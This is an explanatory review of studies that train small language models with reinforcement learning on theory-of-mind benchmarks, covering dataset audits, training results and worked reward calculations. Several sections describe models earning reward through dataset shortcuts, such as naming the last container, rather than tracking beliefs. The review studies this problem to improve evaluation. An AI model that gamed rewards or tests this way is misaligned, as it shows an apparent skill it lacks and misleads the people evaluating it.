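# Does reinforcement learning on narrow datasets teach small language models theory of mind?

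## Theory of mind tests and reinforcement learning: the background

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use these to predict what they will do. In April 2025, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claimed in the title of a study that reinforcement learning "unlocks" theory of mind in small language models. They have since retitled the study *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* In July 2025, Sarangi and Salam (2025) described much the same kind of training in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*.

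In this research, "small" usually means a model with about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), most often from the Qwen2.5 family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Both groups trained such models on short stories in which characters come and go and objects change place, with questions about what each character believes. Both saw large gains on questions like those used in training, but they interpreted the gains differently. Lu and colleagues have since become more cautious, and in their revised paper they raise the possibility that models do well on these tests without reasoning about anyone's mental state.

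### The false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" goes back to a 1978 article by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who investigated whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. The standard test for children, and now for language models, is the false-belief task. The test-taker is given a story in which a character misses a change and so believes something untrue, and must say what that character thinks or will do. In the best-known example, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Then Sally comes back.

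The order of a question is the number of nested mental states in it. "Where is the marble?" is a zero-order question, about a fact, and the answer is the box. "Where will Sally look for it?" is first-order, and the answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble being moved. Children can generally answer this kind of question by the age of four, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order, and the answer is again the basket, because Anne knows that Sally was out of the room.

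In this version the first- and second-order questions have the same answer, so someone who ignored Anne's view would still get the second-order question right. The answers differ if Sally watches through a window without Anne noticing. Sally will then look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket. A good test also needs true-belief stories, in which Sally never leaves and knows where the marble is. Without them, anyone who always named the marble's original location would pass.

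The nesting can go further. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives this third-order example: "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Isabella searches for the milk?"

### What a valid test requires

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adopt two conditions for a valid test from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The first, "non-merging", is that the mental state being tested must differ from the respondent's own. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, illustrate it with a television remote. If you and your friend both believe it is on the sofa, your answer "she thinks it is on the sofa" may simply report your own belief. A language model is not a character in the story, but it receives the whole text and so has more information than a character who left the room. Kim and colleagues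 treat that difference as enough to meet the condition.

The second condition, "mentalizing", is that no simpler process could explain success on the test. Someone who recognises joy from laughter, for example, may only be telling one facial expression from another. A language model might match words in the question to words in the story, or rely on a pattern in how the test's makers wrote their stories.

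Both conditions concern tests, but they also suggest what to look for in a trained model. De Haan and colleagues judge a machine's skill by its behaviour alone and set aside whether it "really" has the skill, which is the only workable approach here. On that view, a model has a general ability if it answers correctly whatever the source of the story, its wording, the answer format or the order of the question, and if its answer changes when an edit to the story changes what somebody knows. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on a dataset without tracking what anyone believes. If every story in a dataset followed the plain Sally-Anne plot, "name the first container" would answer every belief question correctly, but it would fail on a story in which Sally stayed in the room.

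We therefore can't tell from a high score on one dataset whether a model has an ability or a shortcut, because both give the same answers on that dataset. To distinguish them, we need questions on which they give different answers. Kim and colleagues use a related term, "illusory" theory of mind, for a model that answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

### The dispute of 2023

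An earlier argument about much larger models concerned the second condition. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that recent OpenAI models solved many false-belief tasks, and he suggested that theory of mind had emerged in them as a by-product of ordinary language training. Tomer Ullman replied with trivial alterations, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see what was inside, and GPT-3.5 then often gave the wrong answer. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 answered simple comprehension questions about a story far better than first-order belief questions, and first-order questions better than second-order ones. In *ToMChallenges*, Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) got inconsistent answers from three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, when they varied the prompt and the task. Models have improved a good deal since, so the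 failures of GPT-3.5 are poor evidence about the best current systems. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, cope better with altered prompts and stories, though they attribute this to greater reliability in finding the correct solution rather than to a fundamentally new form of social reasoning. Gu and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness, in which models correctly stated what a character believed but mispredicted what the character would do. The objection that a model may be relying on regularities in the test still applies to small models, and with more force, because training on stories of the same type as the test gives a model every opportunity to learn those regularities.

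### Six benchmarks

The training studies draw on a handful of question sets, the oldest of which is ToMi. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, built it after showing that biases in earlier datasets let models answer the questions without theory of mind. A script writes each story and tracks every character's beliefs, so nobody has to label the correct answers by hand. The script discards stories until it has equal numbers with a true belief, a false belief and a second-order false belief.

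Hi-ToM, by He and colleagues, extends the template method to fourth-order theory of mind. Each story has five characters and one to three rounds of moving objects, and in half the stories characters also make deceptive claims to one another. The correct answer then depends on assumptions, such as that a listener believes a claim about an object only if the speaker left the room later than the listener did. Every story comes with a list of these assumptions.

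Other groups moved away from templates. Kim and colleagues had a language model write small talk between several people, one of whom steps out for a coffee and misses part of it. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave characters personalities and motives and added questions about feelings. In its sample story, Amy moves Sam's rubber duck into her own backpack, and one question is what Sam's attitude would be. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a program to assemble stories action by action and search for those whose questions a chosen language model answers badly. The stories can include secret witnesses and distracted bystanders, so one character can see an event without the others knowing. For *ToMATO* (2025), Shinoda and colleagues had language models play characters with assigned personality traits and recorded both the conversation and the characters'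 unspoken thoughts.

| Benchmark | Made by | How the stories were made | What the questions are about | Answer format | Highest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Le and colleagues | Script with templates and distracting sentences | Where an object is, where it was, where characters think it is | One of two containers | 2 |
| Hi-ToM | He and colleagues | Script with templates, five characters, some deception | Where an object is, and nested beliefs about its place | Multiple choice, 15 options | 4 |
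| FANToM | Kim and colleagues | 256 conversations from a language model, checked by crowd workers | What an absent character believes, who knows a fact | Free text, choice of two, list of names, yes/no | 2 |
| ExploreToM | Sclar and colleagues | Program searches for hard plots; a language model can turn them into prose | Places, states of objects, who knows what | Yes/no, or the name of an object, container or room | 2 |
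| OpenToM | Xu and colleagues | Language model writes from a plot; people revise | Place, fullness and accessibility, attitude | Two or three classes | 2 |
| ToMATO | *ToMATO* | Conversations between role-playing language models | Beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge | Multiple choice, four options | 2 |

Raw scores on these sets are not comparable because random guessing gets 50% on ToMi, as *TimeToM* (2024) notes, 25% on ToMATO and less than 7% on Hi-ToM, which has 15 options. The Hi-ToM figure is a little too low as a floor. The average story names about seven containers, so a model that has learned only to pick one of them will be right about one time in seven.

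Scoring rules also matter. Le and colleagues give credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly. He and colleagues use a joint accuracy, which counts a third-order answer only if the answers of order zero, one and two on the same story are also right. These stricter measures expose models that get a hard question right but the easier one beneath it wrong, which would be strange for anyone actually reasoning about beliefs. The answer keys also contain errors. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) corrects mislabelled second-order questions in ToMi and adds sentences to make clear where each container is.

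A harder problem with the script-made sets is that a model could answer their questions without clearly having theory of mind. In ToMi and the simpler Hi-ToM stories, Sally thinks the marble is where she last saw it, and the script computes the answers by tracking what each character saw. A model that learned to do the same might have acquired theory of mind or just a procedure for tracking objects and exits. Sclar and colleagues call such state tracking a fundamental skill underlying theory of mind, since nobody can follow beliefs about a changing world without following the changes. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, find that questions that reduce to tracking are especially open to shortcuts, and they consider questions about intentions a sounder test. The two positions are compatible. Correct tracking for any character, at any depth, would be a real but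 narrow skill that carried over to new stories of the same sort, while a rule that only approximated it on one generator's stories would not carry over.

Most of these datasets were made for testing models rather than training them. Kim and colleagues state that FANToM "is not meant for training", and Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM partly because they thought existing benchmarks were too small and too scripted to train on. A regularity that does little harm in a test can do much more harm when a model trains on thousands of questions that share it and is rewarded for every correct answer.

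### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given correct answers. For the first-order question about Sally, the target is "basket", and each training step adjusts the parameters to make "basket" more probable after that story and question. In these studies, the target is usually the answer without any reasoning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own scored answers instead of having it copy examples. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen. A simple, fixed rule, typically a text comparison, checks each final answer against an answer key. The rewards are called "verifiable" because this check needs no human judge. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that passed more likely and answers that failed less likely. The method works well with stories generated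 by a script, because the script also supplies the answer key.

Before the final answer, the model normally writes a reasoning trace, in which it can work through the story step by step. The reward depends on the answer and on correct formatting, not on whether the trace makes sense. A trace that follows Sally out of the room and back earns the same reward as a single irrelevant sentence if both end in "basket". In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) have their models write an if-then rule instead of a free trace, and they concede that a model could earn high rewards with uninformative rules. To find out whether the trace helps, Zhong and colleagues also train models that must answer without one. They call the two versions "Thinking-RFT" (RL with reasoning) and "No-Thinking-RFT" (RL without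 reasoning).

Results in mathematics raised the hope that such training might teach something general. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with rewards for correct final answers, and the model's reasoning traces grew longer as its accuracy rose. In the Logic-RL project, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial logic puzzles, and it improved on competition mathematics that it had not trained on. Sarangi and Salam tested whether social reasoning would improve in the same way.

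There are reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning can teach theory of mind. Lu and colleagues point out that mathematics has explicit rules, whereas understanding people requires a lot of common sense that no rule captures. De Haan and colleagues cite research in which RLVR only made models quicker to find answers they could already reach before training. If that holds for belief stories too, reinforcement learning could make a small model's existing theory of mind more reliable but could not teach it to a model that lacked it.

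### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A test is in-distribution if its questions come from the same source as the training questions, even though the stories are new. It is out-of-distribution if its questions come from a different source. A model that has learned a shortcut will usually do well on an in-distribution test, because the new stories have the same regularities as the training stories. The main evidence for a general ability is therefore transfer, which is a gain on a held-out test that is due to the training.

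Sarangi and Salam held out three kinds of material from training. They held out all of OpenToM to get a different style of story. They trained on FANToM's yes/no questions but held out its questions that require a list of names, which changes the answer format. They also held out Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions.

How far a question must be from the training data to count as unfamiliar is partly a matter of judgement, and the two 2025 papers differ on it. Both teams trained on lower-order questions and kept fourth-order questions for testing. Lu and colleagues label the fourth-order questions out-of-distribution, although the same script generated them and the training questions. Sarangi and Salam discuss their fourth-order gains together with their in-distribution results.

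## Checking the training questions for shortcuts

Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns the reward, so it makes sense to search the questions for shortcuts before training. Zhong and colleagues presented a way to do this with few resources at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 and applied it to eight datasets.

They began looking for shortcuts because a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on first- and second-order ones, which should be easier. In *擺脫學習偷吃步* ("Getting rid of shortcut learning"), a lecture on the project, their co-author Lo (2026) recalls that the team had noticed the same pattern in the results of Lu and colleagues.

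### Proposing rules and scoring them

The audit starts with a small "seed set" of questions, each with its story, any answer options and the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues sample these questions roughly evenly across topics, orders and correct answers. They show the seed set to a language model and ask it to propose rules that might give the right answers without reasoning about minds. Such rules include naming the last place where the object was seen, picking an option by its length or position, and answering a belief question with the object's real location.

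The researchers turn each proposal into a short program that learns nothing and always gives the same answer to the same question. They run the program on a "probe set", which has no questions in common with the seed set, and compute its accuracy:

A(h) = (1/N) × Σ 1{h(x) = y}

Here A(h) is the share of the N probe questions that the rule h answers correctly. Each x is one question with its story and options, h(x) is the rule's answer, and y is the correct answer. The term 1{h(x) = y} is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't, and Σ adds up these values over the probe set. The probe set has to be separate because anyone can find some pattern in a small sample, and many such patterns fail on new questions.

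Next comes a comparison with a baseline:

A₀ = max{1/K, A_majority}

K is the number of possible answers, so 1/K is the expected score from random guessing. A_majority is the score from always giving the most common correct answer. The baseline A₀ is the higher of the two. A rule h counts as a plausible shortcut if its accuracy A(h) is at least 20 percentage points above A₀ and a binomial test gives p < 0.05. On ToMi, which has two containers per story, a rule needs at least 70% accuracy. On Hi-ToM, which has 15 options, it needs about 27%, or more if one answer is especially common.

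The p-value is the probability of doing at least this well if the rule were no better than the baseline. It matters mostly when the probe set is small. Against a baseline of 50%, 14 right answers out of 20 reach the required 70%, but guessing would do as well about 6% of the time, so the rule fails. With 35 out of 50, which is also 70%, guessing would do as well only about 0.3% of the time, so the rule passes. Zhong and colleagues repeat the procedure three times and flag a dataset if any rule passes. Trying more rules raises the chance that one passes by luck, which is a good reason to use a large probe set.

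### Scoring cues in the wording

A second check looks for superficial differences between right and wrong answers, such as their length or how many words they share with the story. For each feature, Zhong and colleagues compute the mutual information between the feature and correctness:

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) × log( p(z,y) / (p(z) × p(y)) )

Z is the feature and Y is whether an answer is correct. The term p(z,y) is the share of cases where the feature is z and correctness is y, while p(z) and p(y) are the shares of each value on its own. The sum runs over all combinations of z and y. If the feature is unrelated to correctness, p(z,y) equals p(z) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

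They then divide I(Z;Y) by the entropy of Y, −Σ p(y) × log p(y), which measures how uncertain correctness is when the feature is unknown. The result ranges from 0, where the feature gives no information about correctness, to 1, where it fully determines correctness. They average this over all features to get the dataset's lexical score, S_lex, and flag the dataset if S_lex is 0.15 or more.

Suppose every question has two options and the longer one is correct 80% of the time. Correctness has an entropy of 1 bit, and about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain once we know which option is longer, so length scores 0.28. A cue that picks the right option about 72% of the time would score 0.15, which is close to the 70% that a rule needs on such questions. Averaging can hide a strong cue, though. If length scored 0.28 and four other features scored zero, S_lex would be only 0.06 and the dataset would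 pass. Looking at each feature's score as well as the average is safer.

### Four of the eight datasets

The audit flagged ExploreToM, ToMi, FANToM and Hi-ToM. It did not flag OpenToM, ToMATO or the text-and-video datasets MMToM and MuMA-ToM. On the flagged datasets, simple rules scored more than 10 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that had no training on these questions.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the rules together |
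|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a room, name the only or most prominent room | 98% | 87% |
| ExploreToM | If it asks for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% | (as above) |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% | 75% |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", name the first container | 98% | (as above) |
| FANToM | If it asks whether someone knows a fact, answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the short excerpt of the conversation | 85% | 86% where they apply |
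| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% | (as above) |
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost agent leaves | 99% at third and fourth order | 95% over all orders |

Both 2025 studies used only datasets on the flagged list for training. Lu and colleagues trained on ExploreToM and on stories from Hi-ToM's script, and tested on those two sources and ToMi. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, the published version of Sarangi and Salam's study, reports training on combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM.

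Some of the rules are more damaging than others. Both of ToMi's rules answer factual questions, such as "Where is the apple really?" The correct answer to that question is the last container, and a careful reader would give it too. Neither rule applies to questions about what somebody believes. Each rule is right at least 98% of the time where it applies, so the combined figure of 75% must include questions that neither rule covers. The rules therefore provide little evidence that ToMi's belief questions can be answered by a shortcut.

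FANToM's rule about names roughly matches how a good reader reasons, since people who take part in a stretch of conversation usually know what was said in it. The rule about "does not provide" has nothing to do with minds, so a model that learned to reject that phrase would gain reward on FANToM without improving on other tests.

Many of OpenToM's questions ask where a character thinks an object is, yet it passed the shortcut check. This makes it a partial exception to Zhong and colleagues' view that tracking questions invite shortcuts, and suggests that questions about location can be written without an obvious shortcut. For training data, Zhong and colleagues recommend either using real-world material or rigorously auditing synthetic material.

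### Two rules for ExploreToM

The combined figure for ExploreToM is a weighted average. The room rule covers 58% of the questions and is right on 98% of those. The container rule covers 42% and is right on 72%:

0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.568 + 0.302 ≈ 0.87

Zhong and colleagues reach 91% accuracy by adding a third rule, which is to answer with the first container mentioned. If this rule affects only the container questions, accuracy on those must rise from 72% to about 81%.

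Lu and colleagues print a story that shows why the room rule works so well. Abigail puts a flashlight into a toolbox and then moves it to a backpack, both in a backstage tent, while Amelia secretly watches the second move. Kayla and Amelia then come in, and Amelia puts the flashlight back in the toolbox. The question is in which room Abigail thinks Kayla will search for the backpack. This has the form of a second-order belief question, but it doesn't test reasoning about beliefs, because the tent is the only room in the story and therefore the only possible answer.

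The container rule is more harmful. In another example, Evelyn moves a typewriter to a plastic storage bin, and the question is where she will search for it. The last container mentioned is the correct answer because Evelyn put the typewriter there herself. Training on many such questions rewards naming the last container, which gives the wrong answer in the Sally-Anne test.

The 58% and 42% shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for ExploreToM's yes/no questions. The 87% figure therefore presumably covers only the questions that ask for a place.

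### Too many questions answered "yes"

Lu and colleagues found that the correct answer is "yes" for 22% of all ExploreToM questions and "no" for only 4%. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore get about 85% of the yes/no questions right (22 of every 26).

The rule-based part of the audit can't detect this. Always answering "yes" scores at most A_majority, and the test subtracts at least that much from every rule's accuracy, so a constant answer can never beat the baseline, let alone by 20 points. Auditors should therefore also count how often each answer is correct.

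Lu and colleagues left all yes/no questions out of their training data because the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers had significantly impaired the learning of correct reasoning in preliminary runs. However, most of the remaining questions were about rooms and containers, and the other two rules answer those. The researchers could instead have dropped surplus "yes" questions until both answers were equally common, but with so few "no" answers, this would have kept only about 8% of the questions as yes/no items.

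### The Hi-ToM rule, worked by hand

To prevent shortcuts in Hi-ToM, He and colleagues spread the correct answers over the story. They report that 28.7% of the correct answers appear in the first quarter of a story, 27.2% in the second, 18.8% in the third and 25.3% in the last. A rule such as "name the last container" therefore fails, but a rule that refers to an event could still work.

Zhong and colleagues found a rule about the outermost agent, the first person named in a nested question (Oliver in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks ..."). Lo says the correct answer is always the object's location when that person leaves, whatever happens afterwards.

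We can try this on a Hi-ToM story that Lu and colleagues print. Olivia, Chloe, Oliver, Lily and Avery are in a playroom with a tangerine in a blue crate. Olivia moves the tangerine to the blue pantry and leaves, then Chloe leaves, then Oliver. Lily moves the tangerine to a red bottle and leaves, and Avery moves it back to the blue crate and leaves. In a second round, only Olivia, Lily and Oliver return. Olivia again moves the tangerine to the blue pantry, and all three leave, with Oliver last. In a third round, everyone except Chloe returns. Olivia leaves without touching the tangerine. Oliver moves it to a red drawer and leaves, and Lily moves it to a green suitcase and leaves.

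The question is: "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" The answer key says the blue pantry. Oliver leaves the playroom three times, so the rule has three possible readings:

| Which of Oliver's exits | Where the tangerine is at that moment | Does the rule give the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Blue pantry | Yes |
| Second | Blue pantry | Yes |
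| Third | Red drawer | No |

The one-sentence version of the rule doesn't specify which exit to use, but a program has to. If we read the rule in the most natural way and use the last time Oliver saw the tangerine, we get the wrong answer.

Tracing the characters' beliefs also gives the blue pantry, but for a different reason. Chloe is in the playroom only in the first round. When she leaves, the tangerine is in the pantry and Oliver, Lily and Avery are all still there, so as far as she knows, Lily and Avery think it is in the pantry. Oliver saw her leave and knows that she never came back, so the answer is where the tangerine was when she left. Using Oliver's first exit gives the same answer only because nobody moved the tangerine between her exit and his.

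In a second story from the same appendix, the two exits give different answers. Ella leaves a room while a tomato is in a red envelope. Mila moves it to a blue bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, and William moves it back to the red envelope and leaves. Benjamin later tells Ella privately that it is in the bathtub, but Gracie and William don't know about that conversation. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. Gracie leaves only once, so the rule gives only one answer, the red bucket. Tracking the beliefs gives the red envelope, because Ella left before anyone moved the tomato and the other three people in the question all saw her go.

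Two stories are too few to refute an accuracy of 99%, but Hi-ToM's script decides at random whether each character moves the object, so the object will often be in a different container when the outermost agent leaves than when the first agent leaves. The program that scored 99% therefore probably used a more exact rule than the published sentence describes. One rule that fits both stories is to find the last scene shared by all the people named in the question, and to name the object's location when the first of them left that scene. This rule follows from Hi-ToM's assumption that characters see everything until they leave, as long as no later conversation changes what they believe. It also works at any order, so a model that learned it from easier questions could apply it to fourth-order ones. It is debatable whether such a rule is a shortcut, since it amounts to tracking beliefs correctly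 in a narrow family of stories, which excludes any story where someone watches through a window.

### Training on a flagged dataset

To see how shortcuts affect learning, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM. They trained each model in three ways: SFT, RL with reasoning, and RL without reasoning. They then tested the trained models on ExploreToM and on Hi-ToM, which they had kept out of training.

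| Model and test | Before training | After SFT | After RL with reasoning | After RL without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ExploreToM | 49.5% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| 7B, ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| 3B, Hi-ToM | 38.5% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| 7B, Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

All six trained models score above 93% on ExploreToM, but each scores 6 to 10 points lower on Hi-ToM than it did before training. Someone who saw only the ExploreToM results would conclude that the models had improved greatly.

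The losses are about the same under SFT as under RL, so they give no reason to blame RL in particular. If a team trains a small model by RL on ExploreToM and finds no transfer, the cause may be ExploreToM more than RL. The experiment also provides no evidence that RL would succeed with better questions. Zhong and colleagues tested that separately on the datasets that passed their audit.

They also identify the shortcuts as the root cause of the losses, but the experiment supports this less firmly. Hi-ToM stories differ from ExploreToM stories in several ways, including their deceptive claims and their third- and fourth-order questions, and training on any single narrow source might have lowered the scores. A stricter comparison would train the same models on the same number of clean questions and test them on Hi-ToM too. Hou, Huang and colleagues object more broadly in *ToM-Synth* that training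 on evaluation benchmarks leads to narrow overfitting in practice, which would also fit these numbers. Hi-ToM is also on the flagged list, so a lower score there does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse at theory of mind.

Zhong and colleagues also argue that comparisons of training methods and model sizes on flagged data are misleading. On ExploreToM, the 7B model does slightly better without reasoning than with it, and the 3B model matches the 7B model, whereas on the datasets that passed, reasoning and size both help. They suggest that a simple rule needs little capacity, so a larger model gains nothing from its size. A simpler explanation for part of this is that every model scores between 93% and 96%, which leaves little room for improvement, and gaps of one or two points are too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

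### Does the model use the rule?

A dataset that passes the audit may still contain shortcuts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The audit can only score rules that somebody has thought of, and they estimate that a language model finds about 80% of the simple shortcuts. The cut-offs are also conventions. A rule that beats the baseline by 19 points does not count as a shortcut, although it could still earn a model plenty of reward over thousands of training questions.

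The audit also examines only the questions, so it does not show what a particular model has learned. On ExploreToM, the 7B model scored 62% before training, while two simple rules reach 87%, so it was evidently not applying those rules consistently. After training, the models scored between 93% and 96%, above the 91% that the three published rules reach together. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover the same questions, but the trained models probably learned something beyond the three rules, whether that was some tracking of beliefs or other shortcuts that nobody has written down.

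Questions on which the rule gives the wrong answer can show whether a model relies on it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes such a test, which uses short texts about characters' beliefs about colours. The clauses appear in random order, so repeating the last colour mentioned does not reliably give the right answer. The false-belief texts mention two different colours, so a model cannot answer by copying the only colour in the text. A 3B model that could not track second-order beliefs scored 28% on these items, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to name the real colour instead of the believed one. It scored 94% on a variant with only one colour, where copying was enough.

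The same check would work on ExploreToM after training. If a model scores well on container questions where the last container is the right answer and badly where it is wrong, it is using the rule. If it does well on both, it has learned something else. An overall accuracy of 95% does not distinguish these cases when the rule fails on only a small share of the test.

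## Running the training, and what training longer does

Whether a model picks up a shortcut depends partly on what the training rewards and how long it lasts. Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, as did Sarangi and Salam. Both teams rewarded only the format and the final answer, but they used different algorithms, and Sarangi and Salam trained on their questions many more times.

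### The two set-ups

| | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, and a 7B version for very long inputs | 7B |
| Training questions | 3,200 (2,000 from Hi-ToM's script, 1,200 from ExploreToM) | 900 from each dataset in the mix |
| Data mixes | One | Seven, covering every combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM |
| ExploreToM stories | Bare list of actions | Prose versions |
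| Algorithm | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
| Answers sampled per question | 16 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.6 |
| Batch size | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Length of training | 2 epochs (800 steps) | 10 epochs |

Long training in these studies means going over a small set of questions many times. An epoch is one pass through all the training questions. Each of Lu and colleagues' models trained for two epochs and wrote 16 answers per question in each, so it answered every question 32 times. Sarangi and Salam's models answered every question 80 times. The totals are about 102,000 answers for one of Lu and colleagues' models, 72,000 for a Sarangi and Salam model trained on one dataset, and 216,000 for their model trained on all three.

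The temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the model draws each word with the probability it has learned, and at 0.6 it favours the most likely words more strongly. Lu and colleagues chose 1 to encourage exploration. At a lower temperature, the model's answers to the same question are more likely to agree, which leaves fewer differences to compare.

Sarangi and Salam tried to keep models from relying on simple shortcuts. They made a tenth of the Hi-ToM examples factual, and they added true-belief and factual questions to FANToM's false-belief ones, so that a model couldn't succeed by assuming that everyone is mistaken. They chose their ExploreToM questions so that 70% needed theory of mind and 30% needed only simpler tracking. These measures don't stop a model from using other shortcuts, such as naming the only room in the story.

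### The two reward formulas

Both teams add a reward for format to a reward for the answer:

R = R_format + R_answer

The format is correct if the model puts its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. A program then compares the final answer with the answer key. Lu and colleagues use a text pattern that also accepts a full sentence containing the right word or phrase. The possible totals are:

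| Model's output | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format, correct answer | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Correct format, wrong answer | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Wrong format | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0 |

Under both schemes, a correct answer in the wrong format earns no more than a wrong answer in the wrong format.

### One GRPO update, worked by hand

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result of the comparison is the answer's "advantage":

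A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

r_i is the reward of answer i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight well-formatted answers to one question and three are correct. With Lu and colleagues' rewards, the three correct answers get 3 each and the five wrong ones get −1 each:

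mean = (3 × 3 + 5 × (−1)) / 8 = 0.5

std = √((3 × 2.5² + 5 × 1.5²) / 8) = √3.75 ≈ 1.94

A(correct) = (3 − 0.5) / 1.94 ≈ +1.29

A(wrong) = (−1 − 0.5) / 1.94 ≈ −0.77

With Sarangi and Salam's rewards of 1.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.475 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The formula again gives +1.29 and −0.77, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any difference of scale between two reward values. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight under the square root would give +1.21 and −0.72.

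The reward scale does matter when the model breaks the format. If one of the five wrong answers is also badly formatted, its advantage is −1.46 with Lu and colleagues' rewards, against −0.56 for the other wrong answers. With Sarangi and Salam's rewards, the figures are much closer, at −0.93 and −0.73. Lu and colleagues' scheme therefore trains the model more strongly to use the correct format, but neither scheme gives extra reward for good reasoning.

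Now suppose the question is the one about Evelyn's typewriter, and the model reaches the correct answer by different methods. In one trace, it gets there from the fact that Evelyn moved the typewriter to the storage bin herself and so knows where it is. In another, it names the bin because it is the last container in the story. Both traces end in "the storage bin", so both get an advantage of +1.29. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. The update therefore makes the sentence about the last container more likely by the same rule as the sentence about what Evelyn knows.

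If two methods both answer a question correctly, that question can't favour one over the other. Over many questions, the method that is right more often earns more reward. The forum post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works through a case in which a model can solve 80% of tasks honestly, while a trick always works. If the model starts out trying both equally often, training tends to move it towards the trick. A model that rarely tries the trick at the start may not end up relying on it.

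ExploreToM is similar. The two rules from the audit score about 87% and an untrained 7B model only 62%, so traces that happen to follow the rules will get a positive advantage more often than the model's usual attempts. Training would favor tracking beliefs over the rules only if tracking beliefs were more accurate on the training questions, which is hard for a small model that starts out making many mistakes.

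The size of the push depends on how many of the eight answers are correct:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no effect through this part of the update. If only one of the model's answers to a question is correct, the question has a large effect, whether that answer came from insight or a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this extra weight on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong as a bias of the method.

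### Comparing across the whole batch

REINFORCE++, which Sarangi and Salam used, compares each answer with all the answers in the current batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, first subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and then compute:

A_norm = (A − mean of the batch) / (std of the batch + ε)

Suppose a batch has eight questions with eight answers each, all well formatted, and 48 of the 64 answers are correct. Ignoring the penalty for drift, REINFORCE++ gives every correct answer +0.58 and every wrong one −1.73, whichever question it belongs to. If all eight answers to a question are correct, each still gets +0.58, whereas GRPO would give each zero. REINFORCE++ therefore keeps reinforcing answers to questions the model has already mastered, including questions it answers by a shortcut.

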